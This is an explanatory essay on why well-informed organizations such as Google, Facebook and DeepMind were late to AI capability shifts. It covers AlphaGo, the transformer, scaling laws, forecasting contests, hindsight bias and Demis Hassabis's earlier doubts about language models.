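# Why well-informed organizations miss AI capability shifts they could see coming

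## What it means to miss a capability shift

A capability shift is a change in what AI systems can do that is large enough to alter an organization's plans or the risks it must manage. Even organizations full of experts sometimes respond to such shifts late, and Google is the best-known case. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), a paper by eight researchers working at Google, introduced the transformer, a new design for software that processes language. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on that design. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). In the usual account, given in Techzine's *How Google created the transformer model but lost the AI race*, Google developed the technology, "seemingly"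 did not make full use of it, and then was surprised by a competitor. The "seemingly" is warranted because Google's researchers had built a capable chatbot of their own almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Some of Google's expertise had also moved to OpenAI, which thanked one of the eight researchers, Łukasz Kaiser, in the post that announced ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022).

### The technology in brief

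All the systems in this history use neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs improve.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward if the result is good, and the training program makes the rewarded behavior more likely. In a board game, the reward can be a win. CBMM (2016), a research center at MIT, noted that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind group, combined deep neural networks with reinforcement learning.

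A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why this teaches more than one would expect. A large and varied collection of web pages contains natural demonstrations of many tasks. Some pages, for example, give a French sentence followed by its English version, and a model that predicts such pages well must have learned some translation. ChatGPT combined language modeling with reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained a language model further on conversations that people had written, then had people rank several of its answers from best to worst. It used the rankings to train a second model to score answers, and those scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

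The transformer made language models much easier to enlarge. Earlier networks for text mostly processed a sentence one position at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before, which limited how much extra chips could help. A transformer computes, for each word, how relevant every other word is to it, and mixes in information from the others in proportion. During training it can do this for all the words at once. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight processors. It beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems. On English-to-French, it beat every earlier single model, with less than a quarter of the computation used to train the previous best one.

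Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In a language model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every piece of text the model reads. Working out how to adjust the parameters roughly triples that total, so compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to estimate the compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 as 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion pieces of text, or 3.14 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 14,000 times the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations estimated for the larger transformer of 2017, three years earlier, though the two teams made their estimates in different ways. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, some 300 times GPT-3's total, according to Inside Privacy's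 *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a scientific assessment.

### From AlphaGo to ChatGPT

- March 2016: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, wrote that the milestone came "a decade earlier than many predicted".
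- June 2017: Google's researchers published the transformer, which they had tested on translation and on parsing English sentences.
- August 2017: A program from OpenAI beat top professionals at the video game Dota 2, having learned entirely by playing against itself. These were one-on-one matches. The full game has five players on each side, and OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) named that as the next step.
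- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It wrote coherent paragraphs and could answer some questions and translate a little, without any training aimed at those tasks.
- January 2020: Google's researchers presented a chatbot, Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, reported that it came far closer to human conversation than the other chatbots they tried.
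- May 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It could take on many new tasks from a few examples typed into its input.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company had finished training the underlying model early that year.

Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

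### Which late responses count as misses

A late response to a capability shift is a foreseeable miss when three conditions hold. Evidence of the shift existed before it was obvious to everyone. The organization had access to that evidence, because someone had published it or its own staff had produced it. And the organization could have acted earlier with the money, people and authority it had at the time.

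Whether an organization could have seen a capability shift coming depends heavily on the date one picks. In June 2017 Google had a better translation system. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced its design, described plans to try the design on other tasks, and on images, audio and video, but did not mention chatbots. A manager who read it carefully would have had no particular reason to expect ChatGPT. By February 2019 there was much more reason to expect something like it. OpenAI publicly expected its models to improve with more compute and data, and it listed "more capable dialogue agents" among the likely uses.

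Adiwardana and colleagues tested the chatbot Meena by asking crowd workers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the other chatbots scored at least 23 points below Meena. Planners should have given more weight to another result in the same paper. Versions of Meena that predicted text better also conversed better, and prediction error accounted for 93% of the variation in the conversation score. The team concluded that human-level scores were potentially within reach with better prediction. Four months later, GPT-3 demonstrated the abilities of a far larger model.

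The first two tests are fairly easy to answer for Google from early 2020 on, but the third is harder. The crowd workers used common sense to judge replies, so their scores are weak evidence of whether Meena's factual claims would have held up to public scrutiny. Benchmarks can't show whether Google's managers missed the shift or chose to hold a chatbot back, because that depends on the managers' reasons. Anyone applying the tests today also has to allow for hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened.

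A late response to a shift that nobody could have foreseen is not a miss, because it fails the first test. But widespread surprise does not prove that a shift was unforeseeable. If Hassabis is right, many people expected a win like AlphaGo's about ten years later than it came, but a careful reader of the same evidence might or might not have made a better forecast.

Deliberately waiting also differs from missing a shift. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, citing the risk that people would use such models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work and that it was not sure the decision was right, and it promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May 2019 it released a somewhat larger version and listed what it had weighed, including how soon others were likely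 to build the same thing. Even if the decision was a mistake, it was not a miss, because OpenAI had looked at the evidence, decided, and set a date to look again. In practice, the mark of a reasoned wait is a record from before the outcome, since it is easy to claim afterwards that a delay was due to caution.

Management research has a similar idea, the "predictable surprise", which is the subject of a book by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins. A critical blog review, *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), gives the definition as events that surprise people "despite prior awareness of all of the information necessary to anticipate the events". Awareness is a stricter condition than access, since a company's own laboratory can have a finding that nobody in charge knows about. The idea is also limited to problems that are getting worse and will probably end in a crisis, according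 to MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*, whereas a capability shift may just as well be an opportunity. The reviewer's main complaint, that the book builds its case largely on two examples, could also be made against anyone who generalizes from Google and a handful of other AI companies.

### Six steps from evidence to action

Before a piece of evidence changes what an organization does, it has to get through six steps.

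1. The evidence exists. Someone has run the test, published the paper or built the system.
2. Someone interprets it. A person with technical knowledge decides what it means: a trick that works in one game, say, or a method that will carry over to other problems.
3. It gets attention. People with influence over plans spend time on it that they could have spent on something else.
4. Those people value it. They judge what it is worth to the organization, including any existing business it might destroy and any harm it might do.
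5. Someone reports it upward, and it reaches the people who can decide without losing its force on the way.
6. It leads to action. The people in charge commit money and staff, or change a rule, and somebody carries the decision out.

Watkins and Bazerman used a shorter list, asking leaders for recognition, prioritization and mobilization, in an article that West summarizes in *Best In Brief*. The longer list separates interpretation from attention because an expert can study a result for weeks and still misread it. It adds reporting upward because the person who recognizes a shift often can't mobilize anybody. The order is a simplification. Someone usually has to notice a result before interpreting it, but when a finding passes through three levels of management, managers at each level interpret and value it again.

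An invented example shows why it matters where an organization loses the evidence. A company called Tarn answers customer-service messages for airlines. In March, Ines, an engineer there, tests a new language model on 300 old refund requests. It handles 210 correctly, compared with 40 for the previous year's model. That September, a competitor launches an automated service. Tarn launches its own eleven months later, after losing two airlines as customers.

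Perhaps Ines studied the 90 failures, decided that the model was only imitating the form of a refund decision and would soon stop improving, and filed the result away. In that case, her mistake was in how she interpreted the result. She could have tested her interpretation by writing down the score she expected from the next model and checking it, or by having a colleague who disagreed with her go through the same 300 requests.

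Perhaps she thought the result was important and emailed it to the product managers, but an outage took down the booking system of Tarn's largest client that week and nobody opened the message. In that case, more testing would not have helped, because those results would have gone unread too. Tarn needed a scheduled time for product managers to review such results, or someone whose job was to show them the results.

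Or the head of product read the message and believed every word of it. Tarn bills by the hour of staff time, so a model that does 70% of the work would wipe out most of the company's revenue before it earned anything new, and she let the matter lie. Stronger evidence would not have moved her; it might have made her more reluctant. Tarn would have had to give the decision, and a budget, to someone whose results did not depend on hourly billing. (Had she written down her sums and set a date to redo them, this would have been a reasoned wait, possibly a bad one.)

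Suppose instead that she wanted to go ahead, but had told the chief executive in January that automation was years away. Her quarterly report replaced the figure of 210 out of 300 with "promising early results". In this case, the chief executive needed to get the figure from someone who would not be embarrassed by it.

Alternatively, the chief executive saw the real number and agreed at once, but Tarn's lawyers took seven months to approve the use of passengers' data, and the finance department would not release money for hiring until the new year. Everyone at Tarn knew about the shift, but the company did not act on it for most of a year. It could have decided in advance what it would do once a model reached a certain score, and whose budget would pay for it.

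In another version, Ines never ran the test. Tarn then had no evidence of its own about refund requests, and its lateness was a foreseeable miss only if published results already suggested what the test would have shown. Regular testing would have been the right remedy in this version, but Tarn would probably buy it after losing two airlines whatever had gone wrong, because testing is easier to buy than a new way of billing. An outsider who knows only the launch date cannot tell these versions apart. Doing so takes documents from the time, which is why the emails in which Microsoft's executives discussed OpenAI's research are better evidence than most explanations that companies give later.

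## How much could have been foreseen

The fairest way to check whether a capability shift was foreseeable is to read what people predicted beforehand. Go experts recorded predictions about computer Go that differ by years. OpenAI's researchers had a formula that predicted a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) very well. It didn't predict which tasks the model would be able to do, which is what a planner would most want to know. Since 2021, several groups have also run forecasting contests on AI progress, and these provide the evidence that is hardest to dispute.

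### Go before 2016

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the match private until the following January. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) called the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", though only some experts had held that view.

In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion a decade earlier, expected a Go machine of world-champion strength in about ten years. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Hsu got the date almost exactly right, but he expected success to come from faster hardware and the brute-force search that had worked in chess, whereas AlphaGo used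 neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions.

In the spring of 2014, a reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about a year and a half later. Two well-placed people had given the same answer seven years apart, which suggests that people who say "ten years" often mean little more than "not soon".

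Evidence published in December 2014 gave anyone who had shared Coulom's view that spring good reason to drop it. Until then, the best programs had chosen moves mainly by playing out thousands of semi-random games from the current position and counting the wins. That month, two groups published neural networks that learned to predict an expert's next move from the board position. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey at the University of Edinburgh built one. American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) relayed a report in MIT Technology Review that one of the last bastions of human mastery was "about to fall". Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, who all later worked on AlphaGo, built the other. They combined their network with search and expected the approach to produce "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible",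 in a passage reproduced in the discussion forum post *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*.

A last clue came in November 2015, when Hassabis told an interviewer from the Royal Society to expect "quite a big surprise" on Go within a few months. A technology site ran the story under the headline *Google DeepMind Founder Says AI Machines Have Beat Board Game Go* (2015). Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, also mentioned the hint in *Go at Facebook* (2015), while reviewing Facebook's Go program. The AlphaGo paper's estimate of a decade fairly describes what some experts believed before the neural-network results, but it was out of date by late 2015.

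### Facebook's program

Facebook's researchers knew the December 2014 papers and built on them. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) described a program called Darkforest. Two people wrote the paper, Yuandong Tian of Facebook and Yan Zhu of Rutgers University and Facebook, and they thanked a few colleagues for engineering help. They trained a twelve-layer network on records of human games to predict the next three moves instead of one. Training took about two weeks on a single machine with four graphics chips.

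A small gain in the accuracy that researchers could measure during training turned into a large gain in play. The network predicted the expert's next move 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the one that Maddison's group had built. Its best version won 72.6% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program, at a setting where the earlier network had won 11%.

Amateur Go ranks run up to about 7 dan, with professional ranks above them. On an online server, Darkforest's best network played at 3 dan without any search. With search, running on 44 graphics chips, the program held 5 dan, level with the best programs other than AlphaGo. It came third in a computer tournament in January 2016, and Tian and Zhu wrote that it would have come first if a bug in its time management had not made it lose a game it was winning.

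AlphaGo was much stronger than the other programs. Silver and his nineteen coauthors tested a version with eight graphics chips against the leading programs, and it won 494 of 495 games. When they gave the opponents four free moves at the start, it still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen, which had won the January tournament. They had started, as Tian and Zhu had, with a network that imitated human moves, but then improved it by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself. They also trained a second network to estimate who was winning, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

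On January 27, 2016, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, posted "We're getting close" about his company's attempt to beat the best human players with its Go program (British Go Association, *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*). DeepMind announced AlphaGo ten hours later, according to the Guardian column *No Go* (HAL 90210, 2016), or about twelve hours later, according to Inverse's *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win*.

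Zuckerberg may have posted early because he knew the announcement was coming, although the timing makes Facebook look unaware of it. Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race* (2016) quotes an unnamed source who said that people in Facebook's AI team had heard rumors of the announcement, and who believed that Zuckerberg knew too. One anonymous source isn't enough to confirm this.

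Zuckerberg was right that computers were getting close, and they were closer than he said. He also knew about Tian's work, since he mentioned that Tian sat about 20 feet from his desk. But Facebook may have underestimated how far a bigger effort could go. Tian and Zhu had seen slightly better predictions produce much better play, and Silver and colleagues found the same with larger networks. A planner who took that pattern seriously would have expected a team with ten times the people and far more hardware to be well ahead. Still, losing a race at a board game did Facebook very little harm, and two researchers may have been a sensible number to assign to Go.

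### What the scaling law predicted

For language models, researchers had something better than expert guesses. A scaling law is a measured formula that relates a model's prediction error to the computing power, data or size used to train it. Brown and colleagues gave one in the GPT-3 paper of May 2020:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The loss measures prediction error. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a model that was always certain and right would score zero. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

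GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives about 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times more compute, the order of magnitude of the largest training runs of 2025, C is 3.64 million and the loss is about 1.24. A loss of 1.73 means that the model typically assigned a probability of about 18% to the piece of text that came next, and a loss of 1.24 means about 29%.

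The curve is smooth and very flat. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%, and halving it would take nearly two million times the compute. The formula can't hold forever, because it predicts a loss that keeps falling toward zero, while real text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove. But Brown and colleagues found that the law, which earlier work had established on smaller models, held with small deviations over another hundredfold increase in compute. Someone with a budget in 2020 could therefore estimate the next model's loss fairly well.

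The loss did not show what the model would be able to do, because it is an average over everything in the text. Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 pieces of text, ten are the answers to sums. If a model learns arithmetic, the probability it gives the right answers might rise from 10% to 90%, which would cut the loss on those ten pieces from 2.30 to 0.11. Averaged over the whole sample, the loss would fall by only about 0.002, perhaps from 1.730 to 1.728, which is too small a change for anyone watching the curve to notice that the model had learned to add.

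Capability shifts are harder to foresee in tasks with many steps, because steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden jump in performance on the whole task. If a task takes ten steps and one wrong step spoils it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 95% per step it completes the task about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%.

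GPT-3 showed something similar. The next-largest model in its family had 13 billion parameters, and the formula gives a loss of about 1.96 for that model's compute, compared with 1.73 for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues reported that the smaller model added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while GPT-3 almost always got them right. The formula doesn't indicate that two-digit arithmetic, rather than some other skill, would become reliable between those two losses.

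Researchers can foresee more by measuring the link between loss and a particular ability, as Google's team did when it found that versions of Meena with lower prediction error also conversed better. But they need to know in advance which ability to measure, and they need a way to measure it that doesn't understate what the model can do, which is itself difficult. Informed people, some of them at DeepMind, could also accept the curve and still doubt that predicting text would lead to anything general.

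### How forecasters have done

In an early forecasting contest in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had professional forecasters predict the best AI score for June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Google's Minerva model scored about 50%. Some forecasts were more accurate in the follow-up contest for 2023. The best MATH score that year, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, close to the middle of the range he had expected. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers in general had improved by the second year, but superforecasters, who are chosen for their strong records in earlier forecasting contests, still guessed too low.

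The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded them both for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded the others, as described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, four of them about AI benchmarks (standard tests used to compare systems) and contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

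| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions are limited evidence because they aren't independent tests. Whatever made language models better at one of these tasks probably helped with the others, so a forecaster who misjudged the general pace would miss on all of them. Giving a 25% chance to something that then happens is also excusable. A 2.3% chance for the olympiad gold is harder to excuse, though that forecast was almost three years old when the result came in. By the summer of 2025 the outlook had changed, and just before the contest Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about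 AI math capabilities* asked whether an AI might win gold that year.

Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

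By 2025 a more attentive crowd was doing better. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results, including five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
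| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks and 7 points too high on a third. It was about 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. Epoch AI's analyst guessed, from the reasons a few dozen people gave, that forecasters had failed to extend the Cybench trend and had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

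The respondents were an unusual group. Most had come through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Those with later dates for human-level AI scored about the same as the others, if anything slightly better, so a general expectation of fast progress does not seem to explain why the group did well. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and gave later respondents useful information. Going by the figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people counted there answered after the announcement.

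They were furthest off on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Even enthusiasts looking one year ahead were much less reliable on demand and risk than on benchmark scores, and a company planning its future needs to know about demand and risk at least as much.

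The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a standing panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best system to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader's comment below the post points out that the section had only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from GPT-5.2 solving five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one.

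The April and May 2026 survey wave used a more robust measure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts predicted the right direction and a plausible amount of change, but most of the increase they expected over eight months happened in less than three weeks.

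Other answers from 2026 will take much longer to score. In the same wave, the median expert gave 2050 as the year when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at an affordable cost. The post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes a similar question from the panel, because asking what panelists will think is different from asking what will happen. Later waves covered major risks from AI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) and AI's effects on health and wealth.

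### Hindsight and selective memory

Someone defending Google or Facebook could reply that hindsight bias makes the papers that turned out to matter look like warnings.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how strong this effect is. He gave people a short account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some participants read only the account, while others were also told that one of the four outcomes had happened. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, based on the account. Participants who were told no outcome put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those who were told the British had won put it at more than one in two. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still couldn't set it aside.

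Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, he and Ruth Beyth also asked people to estimate the chances of various events. When later asked to recall their estimates, many remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An engineer who says today that everyone in the building could see ChatGPT coming in 2020 may be sincere, but that memory is poor evidence of what people expected at the time.

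Selective memory is another problem, because people remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the ones that didn't. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the post that announced the program, placed it in a line of machine victories at games that included IBM Watson's 2011 win on the quiz show Jeopardy! IBM then promoted Watson heavily as an aid to doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without ever using it to treat patients, and IBM sold much of its health-data business in 2022. An executive who concluded from AlphaGo in 2016 that winning a game proves little about useful work could have pointed to Watson as a recent, expensive example. Also in 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, which did not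 happen.

People have complained for decades that AI as a whole falls short of its promise, but memory can distort that history too. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past forecasts and found that excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerated even that peak. People are selective about which false alarms they retell, just as they are about missed warnings. No one has collected all the demonstrations that looked as promising as AlphaGo or GPT-2 and counted how many led to real advances. Without that count, no one can say how often a firm that acted on every promising result would have wasted its money.

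The forecasting contests largely avoid both problems. The organizers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, kept the original forecasts, and scored all of them. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who were too cautious about AI were too hopeful about climate technology. Superforecasters expected facilities that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. Their low estimates for AI therefore reflect something specific to AI rather than a general doubt about new technology, at least on the benchmarks the organizers picked.

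The dated documents on Go and language models are still evidence, but weaker evidence because someone had to select them. After December 2014, there was published reason to expect strong Go programs well before 2024. After May 2020, there was published reason to expect that larger language models would keep improving by a calculable amount and would gain further abilities that nobody could name in advance. The documents do not support the idea that AlphaGo in 2016 pointed towards ChatGPT, or that anyone reading the GPT-3 paper could have known how popular a chatbot would be. But a manager at Google could have acted on the published evidence without predicting ChatGPT, by asking what the company would do if the next model could hold a good conversation, and reconsidering when the next model came.

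## Technical convictions inside strong research groups

A Google manager who wondered in 2019 whether the next language model could hold a good conversation would probably have asked the company's researchers. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google-owned DeepMind, thought at the time that language models were a dead end. He had thought about them carefully and had two reasonable arguments against them, which he gave up only when he saw GPT-3.

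Technical convictions can lead an organization to misinterpret evidence it already has. Knowing more about a field often helps people interpret evidence, but people who know a field well also have firm views about what can work in it.

### Hassabis's two arguments

Hassabis explained his reasons to the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed him for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026). They spoke after ChatGPT's release, so Hassabis may have tidied his reasons in hindsight. But his doubts about language date back at least to DeepMind's founding business plan, which listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses". Mallaby quotes the plan in an excerpt in UX Magazine.

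The grounding argument starts from the AI programs of the 1990s. Such a program might have a database entry stating that a dog has legs. It could connect the word "dog" to the word "legs", but faced with a real dog, it could not tell which pixels were the legs. Hassabis suspected that a language model would have the same trouble on a larger scale. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. To understand a word like "heavy", a system has to connect it to something outside language, such as the effort of lifting.
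2. Text connects words only to other words.
3. So a system that learns only from text can't understand the physical world, however much it reads.

He used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, or how heavy it feels in the hand. This belief was reasonable because older programs had failed in this way, one school of neuroscience holds that nobody can properly perceive the world without acting in it, and DeepMind's own successes had come from systems that acted and received rewards.

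The second premise failed because people write about the world they live in, so regularities in the world show up in text. A story in which a glass falls on a tiled floor usually continues with broken glass, while one about a plastic cup does not. A model that predicts both stories well has learned something about glass and plastic from text alone. Hassabis now says that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought".

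Hassabis also credits the people companies hire to rate models' answers, who pass on some of their experience of the world. But this can't be what changed his mind. In a separate interview with UX Magazine, Mallaby says that Hassabis reversed his position in 2020 because of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Part of the first premise may still be true, because nothing GPT-3 did showed that it knew what weight feels like. But the argument holds only if the missing sensation shows up as a missing ability, and in most of what people typed into these models it didn't.

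The variety argument applies even if a model can learn about the world from text, because text might cover too little of the world. Hassabis told Mallaby that five or ten years earlier, he would have put the range of possible human behavior at something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information. He estimates that the internet holds about fourteen trillion (1.4 × 10¹³) words. He was speaking loosely, and bits and words are different units, but taken at face value, the figures imply that the internet covers about one part in 10³⁷ of what people might do. If so, a model trained on it would handle familiar passages and fail at nearly everything else.

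Nobody had measured this, and many specialists shared the worry. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, Moore still argued in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* that limited resources might keep larger models from approaching understanding. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a 2022 survey of language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

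Hassabis now thinks he overestimated the variety of human experience. He puts the number of possible experiences at perhaps ten trillion, and says that if his earlier view had been right, training on the internet would have produced something "pathetic". He may be correct, but his argument also requires the unstated premise that a model can handle only situations very like those in its training text. There is direct evidence against that premise. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, yet the model answered about 80% of such problems correctly. If models can generalize like this, human life could be as varied as Hassabis first thought and a few trillion words might still be enough. GPT-3 had been trained on only 300 billion tokens, roughly 2% of his figure for the internet, when it changed his mind.

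DeepMind could have tested either argument with little effort. A researcher could have written a hundred questions about dropping, pouring and lifting things, then compared the scores of GPT-2 and each larger model as it came out. Hassabis called his question about Wikipedia a thought experiment, but by 2019 researchers could have run it as a real one.

The belief in grounding shaped what DeepMind built. Mallaby says that around 2017 its researchers made a simulated natural environment called Gaia, reasoning that human intelligence had grown out of contact with irregular things such as trees and grass. They would give a reinforcement-learning agent a task such as picking apples, but an agent that never happens to pick an apple never gets a reward to learn from. If picking one took twenty correct moves in a row, with five options for each move, random behavior would succeed about once in 95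 trillion attempts. DeepMind didn't have the computing power to get past this problem, and the project stalled.

### Two outside explanations

Hassabis describes a scientific mistake. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, offered a broader explanation before anyone knew the outcome. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), he argued that DeepMind held a weak version of the belief that larger networks become more intelligent. Its researchers expected to rebuild something like a mammal's brain piece by piece. Each piece could be large and expensive, but somebody first had to find the right algorithm for it. OpenAI's researchers were betting on a strong version, in which an existing simple design would develop new abilities as they enlarged it. Branwen also thought DeepMind felt no need to gamble because it had Google's money behind it.

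He thought Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" to spend heavily on such a speculative idea. He suggested that when it did build very large models, it was mostly for products like Google Translate.

Branwen had no inside knowledge of either laboratory, and he qualified his claim that they lacked a vision with "As far as I can tell". He has also edited the essay since 2020. What Hassabis later told Mallaby supports Branwen's account of DeepMind. His account of Google Brain fits the evidence less well, because the team behind Google's chatbot Meena hoped to reach human-level conversation through better prediction. Branwen also admits that Meena and similar models had made him suspect that the gains from scale were starting to shrink. Since even someone so sympathetic to scaling had this suspicion, the Meena results were less clear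 at the time than they look now.

A shortage of computing power is hard to blame, given one figure in his essay. OpenAI had estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, and GPT-3 took only about twice as much. DeepMind had already been willing to use computing power on that scale for a board game.

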